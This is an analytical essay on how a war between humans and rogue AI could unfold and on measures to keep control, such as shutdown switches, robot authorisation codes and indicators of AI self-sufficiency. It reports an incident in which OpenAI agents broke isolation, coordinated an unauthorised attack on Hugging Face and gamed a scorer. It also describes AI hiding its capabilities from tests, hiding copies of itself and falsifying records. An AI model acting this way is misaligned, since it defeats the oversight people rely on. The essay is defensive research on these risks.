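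Other evidence on reprisals is mixed. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate killing often backfires. If soldiers burn a village whether or not its people helped the rebels, obedience no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining the rebels may be less dangerous. But this depends on whether the rebels can offer some protection. In a 2009 article, Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not. Rebel attacks afterwards fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

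A human-level AI with good surveillance could often avoid this problem by punishing only the people who had helped the rebels, which would give everyone else a strong reason to obey. Once the AI no longer needed human workers, the main practical limit on its reprisals would be the cost of weapons. At that point, guerrilla warfare would be most dangerous for the population and least likely to succeed.

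### Why people would serve the machines

Occupiers have rarely governed large populations with only their own people. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, ran the administration that ruled almost 300 million people in India. The army had roughly 75,000 British soldiers and 150,000 Indian ones, fewer than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants. Indians also made up most of the police and nearly all the clerks and tax collectors.

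Germany relied on French officials in the same way during the Second World War. It had only a few thousand police of its own in occupied France. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days, and the Germans deported most of them to Auschwitz. The French police knew the streets and had a register of the people they were looking for.

A small force can rule a population that isn't fighting back, but it can very quickly become inadequate once people take up arms. Mack notes that France held Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, nearly 200,000 troops were not enough.

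Kalyvas used evidence from villages in southern Greece in 1943 and 1944 to argue that people mostly collaborate with whichever side firmly controls the place where they live, even if they had preferred the other. That side can protect those who help it and punish those who don't. Mack similarly observes that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe thought surrender was better than resistance until Germany began to lose.

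If this pattern held, many people would serve an AI they hated, and not only for pay or out of fear. Some would denounce a neighbour over an old quarrel. An engineer might stay at the waterworks because the city would otherwise have no water, and a police officer might work for the machines rather than leave the streets to armed gangs. Some people might also think the AI governed better than the politicians it replaced.

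Kalyvas's finding also suggests that people would not have to win over every collaborator before a revolt, because many would change sides once rebels held their town and could protect them. The hard part would be holding the town long enough. Drones could punish a town, but they could not easily protect an informer from neighbors at night. Where the machine side had drones but no ground force, perhaps neither side would have enough control to get much help from residents.

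The machine side's need for collaborators would depend on the stage of its industry. In the dependent stage, it would need them as police, supervisors and officials as well as factory workers, and mass desertion could leave it unable to control whole cities. In the mixed stage, machines could guard fixed sites and watch the streets, while people searched buildings, questioned suspects and dealt with crowds. A self-sufficient machine side could do without collaborators, although it might still pay informers because they were cheap.

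Collaborators would also know that their usefulness was temporary. A police officer whose robot replacement was two years away would have little reason to trust a promise of lifelong protection, and might do better to change sides while that could still affect the outcome. But each officer would be safer if others deserted first, so they might all wait too long.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

Rulers who depend on people to enforce their orders risk having those people refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig, and the security forces sent to stop them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and even more informers, but surveillance could not keep the government in power when it was unwilling to use force.

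One officer's refusal may not be enough to stop a crackdown. In Beijing that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government removed him, and other units cleared the square, killing many people.

Anyone trying to seize power has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that automation could remove this check, because a leader whose robots and AI systems did the same work would no longer need human cooperation. They mainly worry about a small group using AI to take over a country, but the argument also applies to an AI acting for itself.

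Their remedy is to build military AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. Such AI could be a more dependable check than soldiers, who may obey an unlawful order out of fear. But if AI systems are holding down a hostile population on their own behalf, that remedy has already failed.

Losing this check would hurt peaceful resistance even more than it would hurt guerrilla warfare. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, partly because soldiers and officials were more likely to change sides when the protesters were unarmed. Protesters could not win over robots this way.

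A human resistance could win over the people who worked alongside the robots. If the machine side used two human police officers per 1,000 inhabitants, a country of 330 million would have 660,000 officers, many with weapons and access to guarded buildings. The machine side could reduce the risk of revolt by giving them few weapons, watching them constantly and posting them far from home. But these measures would also make them less useful as police, because much of their value would come from knowing the neighbourhood.

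## Divided states and divided AI systems

Governments would face much the same choice as police officers and engineers living under the machines. A country could fight the machine side, stay out of the war or join the side it expected to win. The AI systems might not stay united either, and some could fight for people.

### Why a government might stay out

Rivalries between governments would continue during a war with AI. If one country sent its army against the machines and its neighbour did not, the neighbour might end up stronger whoever won. The AI systems could offer to leave a country alone, sell it cheap goods or protect it from a rival. The country's leaders might doubt the promise but accept it anyway, because refusing could bring an attack within days, while a betrayal might be years away.

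In August 1939, the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, although each regarded the other as an enemy. The Soviet government gained time and eastern Poland, and it supplied Germany with grain and oil until the Germans invaded in June 1941. Sweden stayed neutral throughout the war and sold Germany iron ore for most of it.

An invented example shows how little it might take to keep countries apart. Two governments each value victory over the machines at 1, defeat at 0 and neutrality at 0.4, since a neutral country keeps its independence for now but may lose it later. They have a 70% chance of winning if both fight, and a country that fights alone has a 10% chance. If one government thinks the other will fight with probability p, the value of fighting is

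0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

That exceeds 0.4 only if p is above 50%. If the machine side offers terms that raise the value of neutrality to 0.6, p has to be above 83%. If the offer is worth more than 0.7, neither government will fight, even if it is certain that the other will. Larger alliances are even harder to form. If victory required ten governments and each had an independent 90% chance of joining, all ten would join only 35% of the time.

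Governments could improve these odds by agreeing in advance to fight together. They would also value neutrality less if they expected the machine side to keep growing and break its promises.

### How Cortés won with local allies

Shulman's example of a takeover with local help was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes it in more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but the inhabitants rebelled and the Spaniards had to fight their way out in 1520, with heavy losses.

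They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and started a general uprising from there. Many cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined Cortés and later left him. For the final assault on the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of the winning army.

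Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover might look more like people fighting other people who have AI advisers than like people fighting robots. The advisers would become the real rulers, and obedient humans would put down revolts by the rest. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

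Critics objected that disease explained the conquest of the Aztecs better than weapons or diplomacy. Smallpox killed a large part of the population and left the Aztec leadership in disorder. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from a plague. But Afonso wanted only ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire.

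Disease is a good reason to doubt that 500 Spaniards with a modest lead in weapons could have beaten a healthy empire. It is a weaker explanation for why so many local people fought for the Spaniards, since smallpox was killing those allies too.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, also credits the Spaniards with greater diplomatic skill. He thinks this came from experience, because they had conquered unfamiliar peoples before and the Aztecs had never met anyone like the Spaniards. A human-level AI would not have this advantage over today's governments, whose diplomats can read about Cortés as easily as it can.

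One commenter on the talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the local peoples did not see themselves as one side. They were enemies who looked for allies against whichever neighbour was strongest. The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as the main danger and the Spaniards as useful allies. They received better treatment than other peoples under Spanish rule, so siding with the Spaniards may have been reasonable.

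The same reasoning could lead a government to join the machines while an old rival still looked more dangerous. But once the machines ran a large industrial base, they might look like the strongest power, and governments that feared them could put aside their quarrels and unite. The machines would therefore find allies most easily before they seemed likely to win.

A government that joined the AI systems might hope to break away later. The Spaniards ruled the Inca empire partly through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and he retreated as his followers grew discouraged.

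### What RAND's players did when they did not know the attacker

Governments might also fail to unite because they disagree about who is attacking them. This was the main problem for the players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" crisis game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the game, each with a different group. All 50 players took the roles of senior American officials. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND.

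In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, the attackers turn out to be AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate or explain their goals.

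The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI spreading | Essential partner |

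The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help shut down networks. A wrong guess could therefore make a second enemy of China, the most important partner against a rogue AI.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also wanted a private channel to China for emergencies involving rogue AI, and ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. In one run, players warned that they might not be able to trust any ordinary phone or computer network, which would make new alliances very hard to arrange.

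Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. Shutting the machines down centrally would be difficult, because many might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need.

Nobody played China or any other foreign government, so the exercise is evidence of how American advisers might argue, but provides little evidence of how other countries would respond. The AI in the exercise also begins in secret. Once AI openly held factories and an army, nobody would doubt that it was an enemy, but governments could still blame the wrong party for a particular attack. The AI could damage a neutral country's power grid and leave false evidence against a neighbour. That would not take superhuman skill. In 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software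 that contained false signs of North Korean origin, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

### Whether AI systems would act as one

Copies of one AI are more likely than governments to stay united, because they start with the same goals and similar ways of thinking and can communicate almost instantly.

Different instructions could still bring copies of the same AI into conflict. One copy might have orders to defend a city while another had orders to keep a chip factory running, and both might need the same power supply. Copies that had worked separately for months would also have different information and might reach different conclusions about the war.

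AI systems from different developers would have more reason to distrust each other, because each might want something different after winning. They could show each other their code, which human leaders cannot do with their minds. But nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, so sharing code might not reduce the distrust much.

Kokotajlo expects competing AI systems to work together despite the obstacles that Karnofsky foresaw, as the Spanish conquistadors did despite their own quarrels. Cortés defied his superiors, defeated the force they sent to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo admits he finds this astonishing, and he does not fully explain why the Aztecs and Incas failed to exploit these quarrels. Their failure shows that divisions among AI systems would help humans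 only if humans found a way to use them.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The best evidence of cohesion among AI agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack, which OpenAI had not authorised, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

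Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat its automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Most of the other 500 agents probably stayed out because they had finished earlier or arrived later, not because they refused to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the main message board as the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One judged it malicious and decided to stay out, and another limited what it was willing to do.

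The agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to. One became a leading coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Investigators did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results to gather information for the group.

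That willingness is less impressive than it sounds, because many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, and other agents used that belief to persuade them. One agent still had a very large budget for further work but agreed to end its run after concluding that its own chances were perhaps close to zero.

Coordination also failed at times. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote shared work that somebody had asked them to leave alone. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. People fighting AI systems could try to exploit such confusion by forging orders, although a careful AI would check signatures automatically.

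Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped. Activity may have fallen because the group lost its leaders or because it lost so many agents, so the incident does not show how well a group of agents would survive an attack on its leaders.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their account. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

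Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, argues that the attack shows AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The incident supports his claim about speed, since the agents organised hundreds of participants in under three days. It is weaker evidence that they coordinate better, because human armies and companies keep far larger groups working together for years.

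Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means a takeover that begins inside an AI company. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and used communication and concealment because doing so helped.

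On either reading, similar agents with a common aim can form a large group quickly, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. But these agents were all OpenAI's models, and a general way to cheat would have helped every one of them. AI systems fighting a war together would have to share scarce factories, electricity and weapons, and they may agree on little about what to do with a conquered country. The incident is therefore much better evidence of how copies of one AI would begin a revolt than of whether rival systems would stay allied until the end.

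### Loyal AI on the human side

If some AI systems stayed loyal to people, the war would be between two coalitions, each with both people and machines. Loyal systems might come from a developer whose AI had not joined the revolt, or from a government that had kept separate data centres and factories. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, at least some players argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI cyberattacks.

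Loyal machines would change the balance quickly, because each one strengthens the human side and weakens the hostile side. Suppose that 1 million people face 1 million machines, and that every person and machine is equally effective. The sides are even if all the machines are hostile. If 400,000 of them are loyal to people, the human side outnumbers the hostile side by 1.4 million to 600,000.

The number of people would matter less as the machines multiplied. If both sides avoided fighting until each side's factories had doubled its machines three times, the human side would have 1 million people and 3.2 million machines against 4.8 million machines. It would have lost its lead, and people would make up 24% of its force, down from 71%. If the human side had started with more than half the machines and its factories had grown as fast as the enemy's, it would have stayed ahead however long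 both sides waited.

A small country with loyal AI and its own drone factories could therefore be a more valuable ally than a populous one with neither. The populous country could still contribute territory and soldiers, and its workers would be very useful while industry depended on them. But other allies might fear that the country with the best AI would dominate them after the war, which would give them another reason to hold back.

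People would also need to know which systems they could trust. A loyal robot's software might contain the hidden weaknesses that Shulman warned about. The machine side could make offers to the loyal AI, perhaps in messages too numerous for people to check. Simple automatic weapons would be less vulnerable to such offers because they have no goals to bargain over, although an enemy could still hack them.

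Even a victory might not put people back in charge. If loyal AI did most of the planning, production and fighting, people could end up like the Tlaxcalans, who helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and then lived under Spanish rule.

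## When the gap in force becomes too wide to close

If the machine side's industry grew faster than people could damage it, the human side would have only a limited time in which to win, no matter who fought for it, and that time could run out before any fighting began.

### Defining the point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people working to reduce the danger from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. He argues that this could happen years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, AI has spread through the economy and makes so much money that nobody can win enough political support to restrict it. In another, a developer still has its superhuman AI under control, but rivals are about to release their own.

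Kokotajlo's definition covers research and politics as well as fighting. A narrower one is more useful for a war. Let P(s, t) be the chance of retaking control with strategy s if people begin it at time t, and let ε be the smallest chance that counts as real, perhaps 5%. The point of no return is the earliest time T for which

P(s, t) < ε for every available strategy s and every t ≥ T.

The condition has to hold at every later time, so a temporary drop in the human army's chances would not count.

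The date also depends on what "available" means. If it covers everything people could physically do, T is the physical point of no return, after which no strategy could succeed. If it covers only what people would choose to do, T is the political point of no return, which can't come later than the physical one. Suppose raids on factories would have a real chance of success for six years and nuclear strikes for ten. If governments would order the raids but not the nuclear strikes, the political point comes four years before the physical one.

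In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is impossible. He wants governments to plan a response to the first kind and prevent the second. But if people won't accept the losses needed to regain control, they are no better off than if it were impossible.

There may be no single day when the gap becomes too wide to close. If people's best chance of retaking control started at 40% and halved every year, it would be 10% after two years and 5% after three, so the date would depend on how low a chance someone considered hopeless. Kokotajlo accepts that influence could fade over several years and that the decline may already have begun.

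### How the point can pass without a battle

Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that, in the standard models, a rising state prefers peace because peace gives its power time to grow. They add that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Human-level AI might also keep the peace while it grew stronger, so a long peace would be poor evidence that people were safe.

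Ordinary business decisions could take away people's best options for retaking control. An army might scrap its older artillery, a power company might remove its manual switches, and a chip factory might stop training technicians because its software now does their work. Each decision might save money, and nobody would see it as a defeat. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" to mean a loss of control caused by years of growing dependence on AI, fading human skills and weaker oversight.

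People might not get a warning from testing AI either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a situation in which people would halt AI development if they knew how capable a system had become. A highly capable system that wants to continue therefore does better by hiding its ability, even if it means people no harm. If every capable system does this, people can learn nothing from a low score, and catching a system hiding its ability does not prove that it is hostile. The result depends on concealment being easy and hard to detect. An AI could hide a skill more easily than a factory, so physical evidence would be more reliable than test scores.

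### Why the best time to fight is the hardest to justify

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a side that is losing power may attack even when both sides know each other's strength and intentions. The two could agree on terms that were better for both than a war, but nobody can force the rising side to keep those terms once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining side may therefore attack because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

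Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this happens. Let d be the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose people have a 60% chance of beating the machines today, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner. Fighting now is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the current total to people. If they wait and the machines' chance of winning rises from 40% to 70%, the machines can demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves people with 0.44, so people should fight now. If the machines' chance would rise only to 60%, the machines could demand 0.48 and people would keep 0.52, so people should make peace.

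The speed of the shift matters too, because Powell's condition applies to the change in power before the two sides can next revise their terms. If the machines' chance rose from 40% to 70% over ten years, and the two sides agreed new terms every year, the chance would rise by only three points between agreements. War would never be better for people than that year's deal. They could reasonably accept the terms each year and still end up much weaker. The condition is also harder to meet when war would be very destructive. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power could satisfy the condition.

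In Powell's model, both sides know the odds. In reality, people would have to decide whether to use force while still unsure how dangerous the AI was. Powell describes a similar problem in Britain after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. Alexander Cadogan, a senior Foreign Office official, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but wrote that "we should not rush to conclusions". British leaders became much surer a year later, when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, but the occupation also gave Germany the Czech arms factories.

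If people wait for proof that an AI is hostile, they could wait until they can no longer win. Suppose, for example, that living with harmless AI is worth 1 to people and defeat is worth 0. Attacking the AI would destroy a fifth of what they have, so victory is worth 0.8. If they wait and the AI is hostile, they lose everything.

| Stage | Leaders' estimate that the AI is hostile | Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
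|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The leaders choose to wait at every stage. If the AI is hostile, they have given up an attack with an 80% chance of success and passed the political point of no return, even though none of their decisions was foolish. They would have attacked at the early stage only if they had put the chance of hostility above 36%.

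In the scenario, the AI has already taken the factories, so people know it wants power, but they might still hope it would treat them well. The same arithmetic applies if "hostile" means the AI intends to take what people have left.

Fear of losing power later can also start a war too easily. Fearon says that German leaders took greater risks in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength, though he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that rival countries might attack each other's AI projects out of a similar fear, since no treaty could restrain the winner of the AI race. Such a war would leave humans weaker in any later fight against AI.

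### A projection of robot output

How long people had to act would depend partly on how fast the machine force grew. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 humanoid robot shipments for 2026. In the earlier attrition example, 10,000 new machines a day cancelled out a two-to-one human advantage. That is 3.65 million a year, or about 61 times the 2026 figure. If output multiplies by g every year, the time needed to reach it is

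ln(61) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Output each year multiplies by | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10,000 a day | Reached in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | A market forecast of 500,000 in 2030 | 7.8 | 2034 |
| 2 | Assumed yearly doubling | 5.9 | 2032 |
| 3.7 | First half of 2026 compared with first half of 2025 | 3.1 | 2029 |

The starting number matters much less than the growth rate. If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 instead of 60,000, yearly doubling would take 6.2 years instead of 5.9.

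The total number of robots built could become a problem sooner than the number built each day. If output doubled every year, makers would have built 3.8 million humanoids by the end of 2031. If none wore out and each was as useful as a soldier, that would be more than the 2.6 million that might be needed to garrison a country the size of the United States.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats every humanoid as a fighter under the AI's control, although few of today's robots can do useful work. The threshold is based on invented numbers. Growth of 3.7 times a year is unlikely to last, because production would then exceed the level Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

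Ukraine already claims to make far more than 10,000 drones a day, but people build them and do most of the flying. Any estimate of when humans could no longer retake control by force therefore has to account for how much of this work people still do, as well as the number of machines.

### What to measure

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. The recommendation is based on a model of AI far more capable than people. If such an AI does not care about people, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need. Their leverage is the share of its output the AI would lose without their cooperation plus the share they could destroy in a conflict.

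Suppose people need 20% of all resources. If the AI would lose 10% of its output in a walkout by human workers, and people could destroy another 15%, their leverage is 25%, which is enough. If better robots reduce the loss from a walkout to 3%, people's leverage drops to 18%, and the AI no longer has a reason to leave them 20%, even though neither side has attacked or broken an agreement.

The indicators below cover both kinds of leverage. Governments publish few of the numbers needed, so several of the readings are only rough descriptions.

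| Indicator | Why it matters | Latest reading, end of 2026 | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms output without workers | Decides whether a strike can stop the supply of weapons | No known arms factory can keep producing for long without people | Output after a walkout is enough to replace losses in battle |
| Machines repairing machines | Decides how long an automated force can last | Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, and few can handle unfamiliar objects | Robots keep one another running for months and make their own spare parts |
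| Manual control of power grids | Lets people cut off the AI's electricity and restore their own | Varies by country; Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours of a cyberattack in 2015 | People can't stop or restart major power stations without software |
| Armed robots per soldier | Shows what would happen if the robots changed sides | No reliable world count; most of Ukraine's ground robot missions are supply runs | One per soldier if equally effective, or one per two soldiers if each robot is four times as effective |
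| Weapons that fire without an operator | Removes the chance that operators will refuse orders | Some air defences can; people still choose most drone targets | The main attack weapons can find and choose targets alone |
| Human-held stocks and skills | Decides how long people could fight and run industry without the AI | No reliable world count; armies increasingly buy networked weapons | Stocks would run out, or skilled workers retire, before people could replace them |

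The levels for armed robots follow from Lanchester's square law, on the assumption that every robot joins the enemy and neither side receives reinforcements. If the robots' side also had working factories, fewer robots would be enough.

Arms output without workers is probably the most important indicator. Once it is high, the others mostly affect how long people can hold out.

The surest way to measure how much a factory depends on human workers would be to send them home and see how long it keeps running. One night without workers, as at Samsung, is too short a test, so governments could require longer trials in arms factories and power stations. They would need to send human inspectors, because an AI that ran the site could falsify its production records.

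Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could also watch for steps toward AI self-sufficiency, since an AI attempting a takeover would try to become more self-sufficient. This warning sign would be hard to interpret, however, because ordinary companies take many of the same steps to save money.

### Switches and locks

Gruetzemacher proposes two physical safeguards against an AI that people could otherwise never overcome. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and their hardware would enforce this so that no software could override it. Large power stations would have manual shutdown controls, and restarting a station would require more than one person on site.

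It makes sense to require more people to restart a station than to shut it down. Suppose each of two operators has an 80% chance of being able and willing to pull the switch. If either can do it alone, the shutdown works 96% of the time. If the AI has a 20% chance of forcing each operator to restart the station and needs both, it succeeds 4% of the time. These figures assume that the operators act independently, and the AI's odds would be much better if it held both of their families hostage.

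Deciding how long a robot's authorisation code should last involves a harder compromise. If each code lasted 30 days, hostile robots could fight for up to a month after people stopped sending codes. If each lasted one day, a jammed radio link could stop an army's loyal robots during a war with another country. Generals would therefore want long-lasting codes, or none at all.

The locks on robots would also lose their value once the AI controlled the robot factories, because it could build new ones without them. If the number of robots doubled every year, half would have no lock after one year, and three-quarters after two. An authorisation system could stop a revolt in its first weeks but would do little in a long war, unless people also controlled the supply of some part that every robot needed.

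Gruetzemacher wants safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits, so that they could hold even against superintelligent AI. Human-level AI should be easier to stop, but people have defeated physical separation before. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. An AI with human collaborators could try the same thing.

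Even a successful shutdown might not last. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could hide copies of itself on ordinary devices and return once people restored power and networks. He admits that many of his safeguards may do little unless countries adopt them widely. One country with unlocked robots and no shutdown controls could give the AI a safe place to rebuild.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Stores of food and medicine could delay the political point of no return by making drastic action less harmful to people, though they would not weaken the AI. In the example with three stages, an early attack destroyed a fifth of what people had. If preparation reduced that to a twentieth, the attack would be worth 0.76, and leaders would choose it once they put the chance of hostility above 24% instead of 36%. Gruetzemacher adds that preparation could deter an AI, because it makes the threat of a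 shutdown more credible.

His rule for when to act might still cause people to wait too long. He suggests using a measure only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. That is sensible for an accident, where there is no opponent. But if the machine side is growing, people may have to act before it has done much damage, and the rule works only if they count the damage that would come later.

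Controlling the supply of something the AI needs would give people leverage only if suppliers acted together. In Mohseni's model, competing groups that sell the same input undercut one another until none gains anything from the AI's dependence. For example, ten countries that made the same chips would each have an incentive to break a boycott. If one small group controlled the supply, it could protect itself and leave everyone else with nothing.

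### Agreements with the AI

People could also try to slow the shift in power by agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein proposes limits on further improvements to AI with roughly human-level power, so that neither side has to fear what the other will become. Fearon notes that a rising side may benefit from limiting its own strength, because this can save it from attack. The AI side might therefore accept a limit on its factories, at least while people could still do it serious harm.

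Goldstein thinks compromise is unusually hard on questions like whether an AI should accept an off-switch, because accepting one makes the AI weaker, and it can't be sure that people won't then demand more.

Powell's work suggests a partial answer, because small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds only slightly. In his model, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything, fighting becomes certain only when a single concession changes the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. One switch for the whole machine side might do that, but a switch at a single data centre would not. The machines could therefore hand over control one site at a time, with people giving something in return at each step.

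Mohseni advises making such commitments while people can still halt AI development, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater power. An agreement would also need some way to remain in force after the AI gained that power. If the AI could rebuild every site without human help and defend it against human attack, it could remove the switches at any time.
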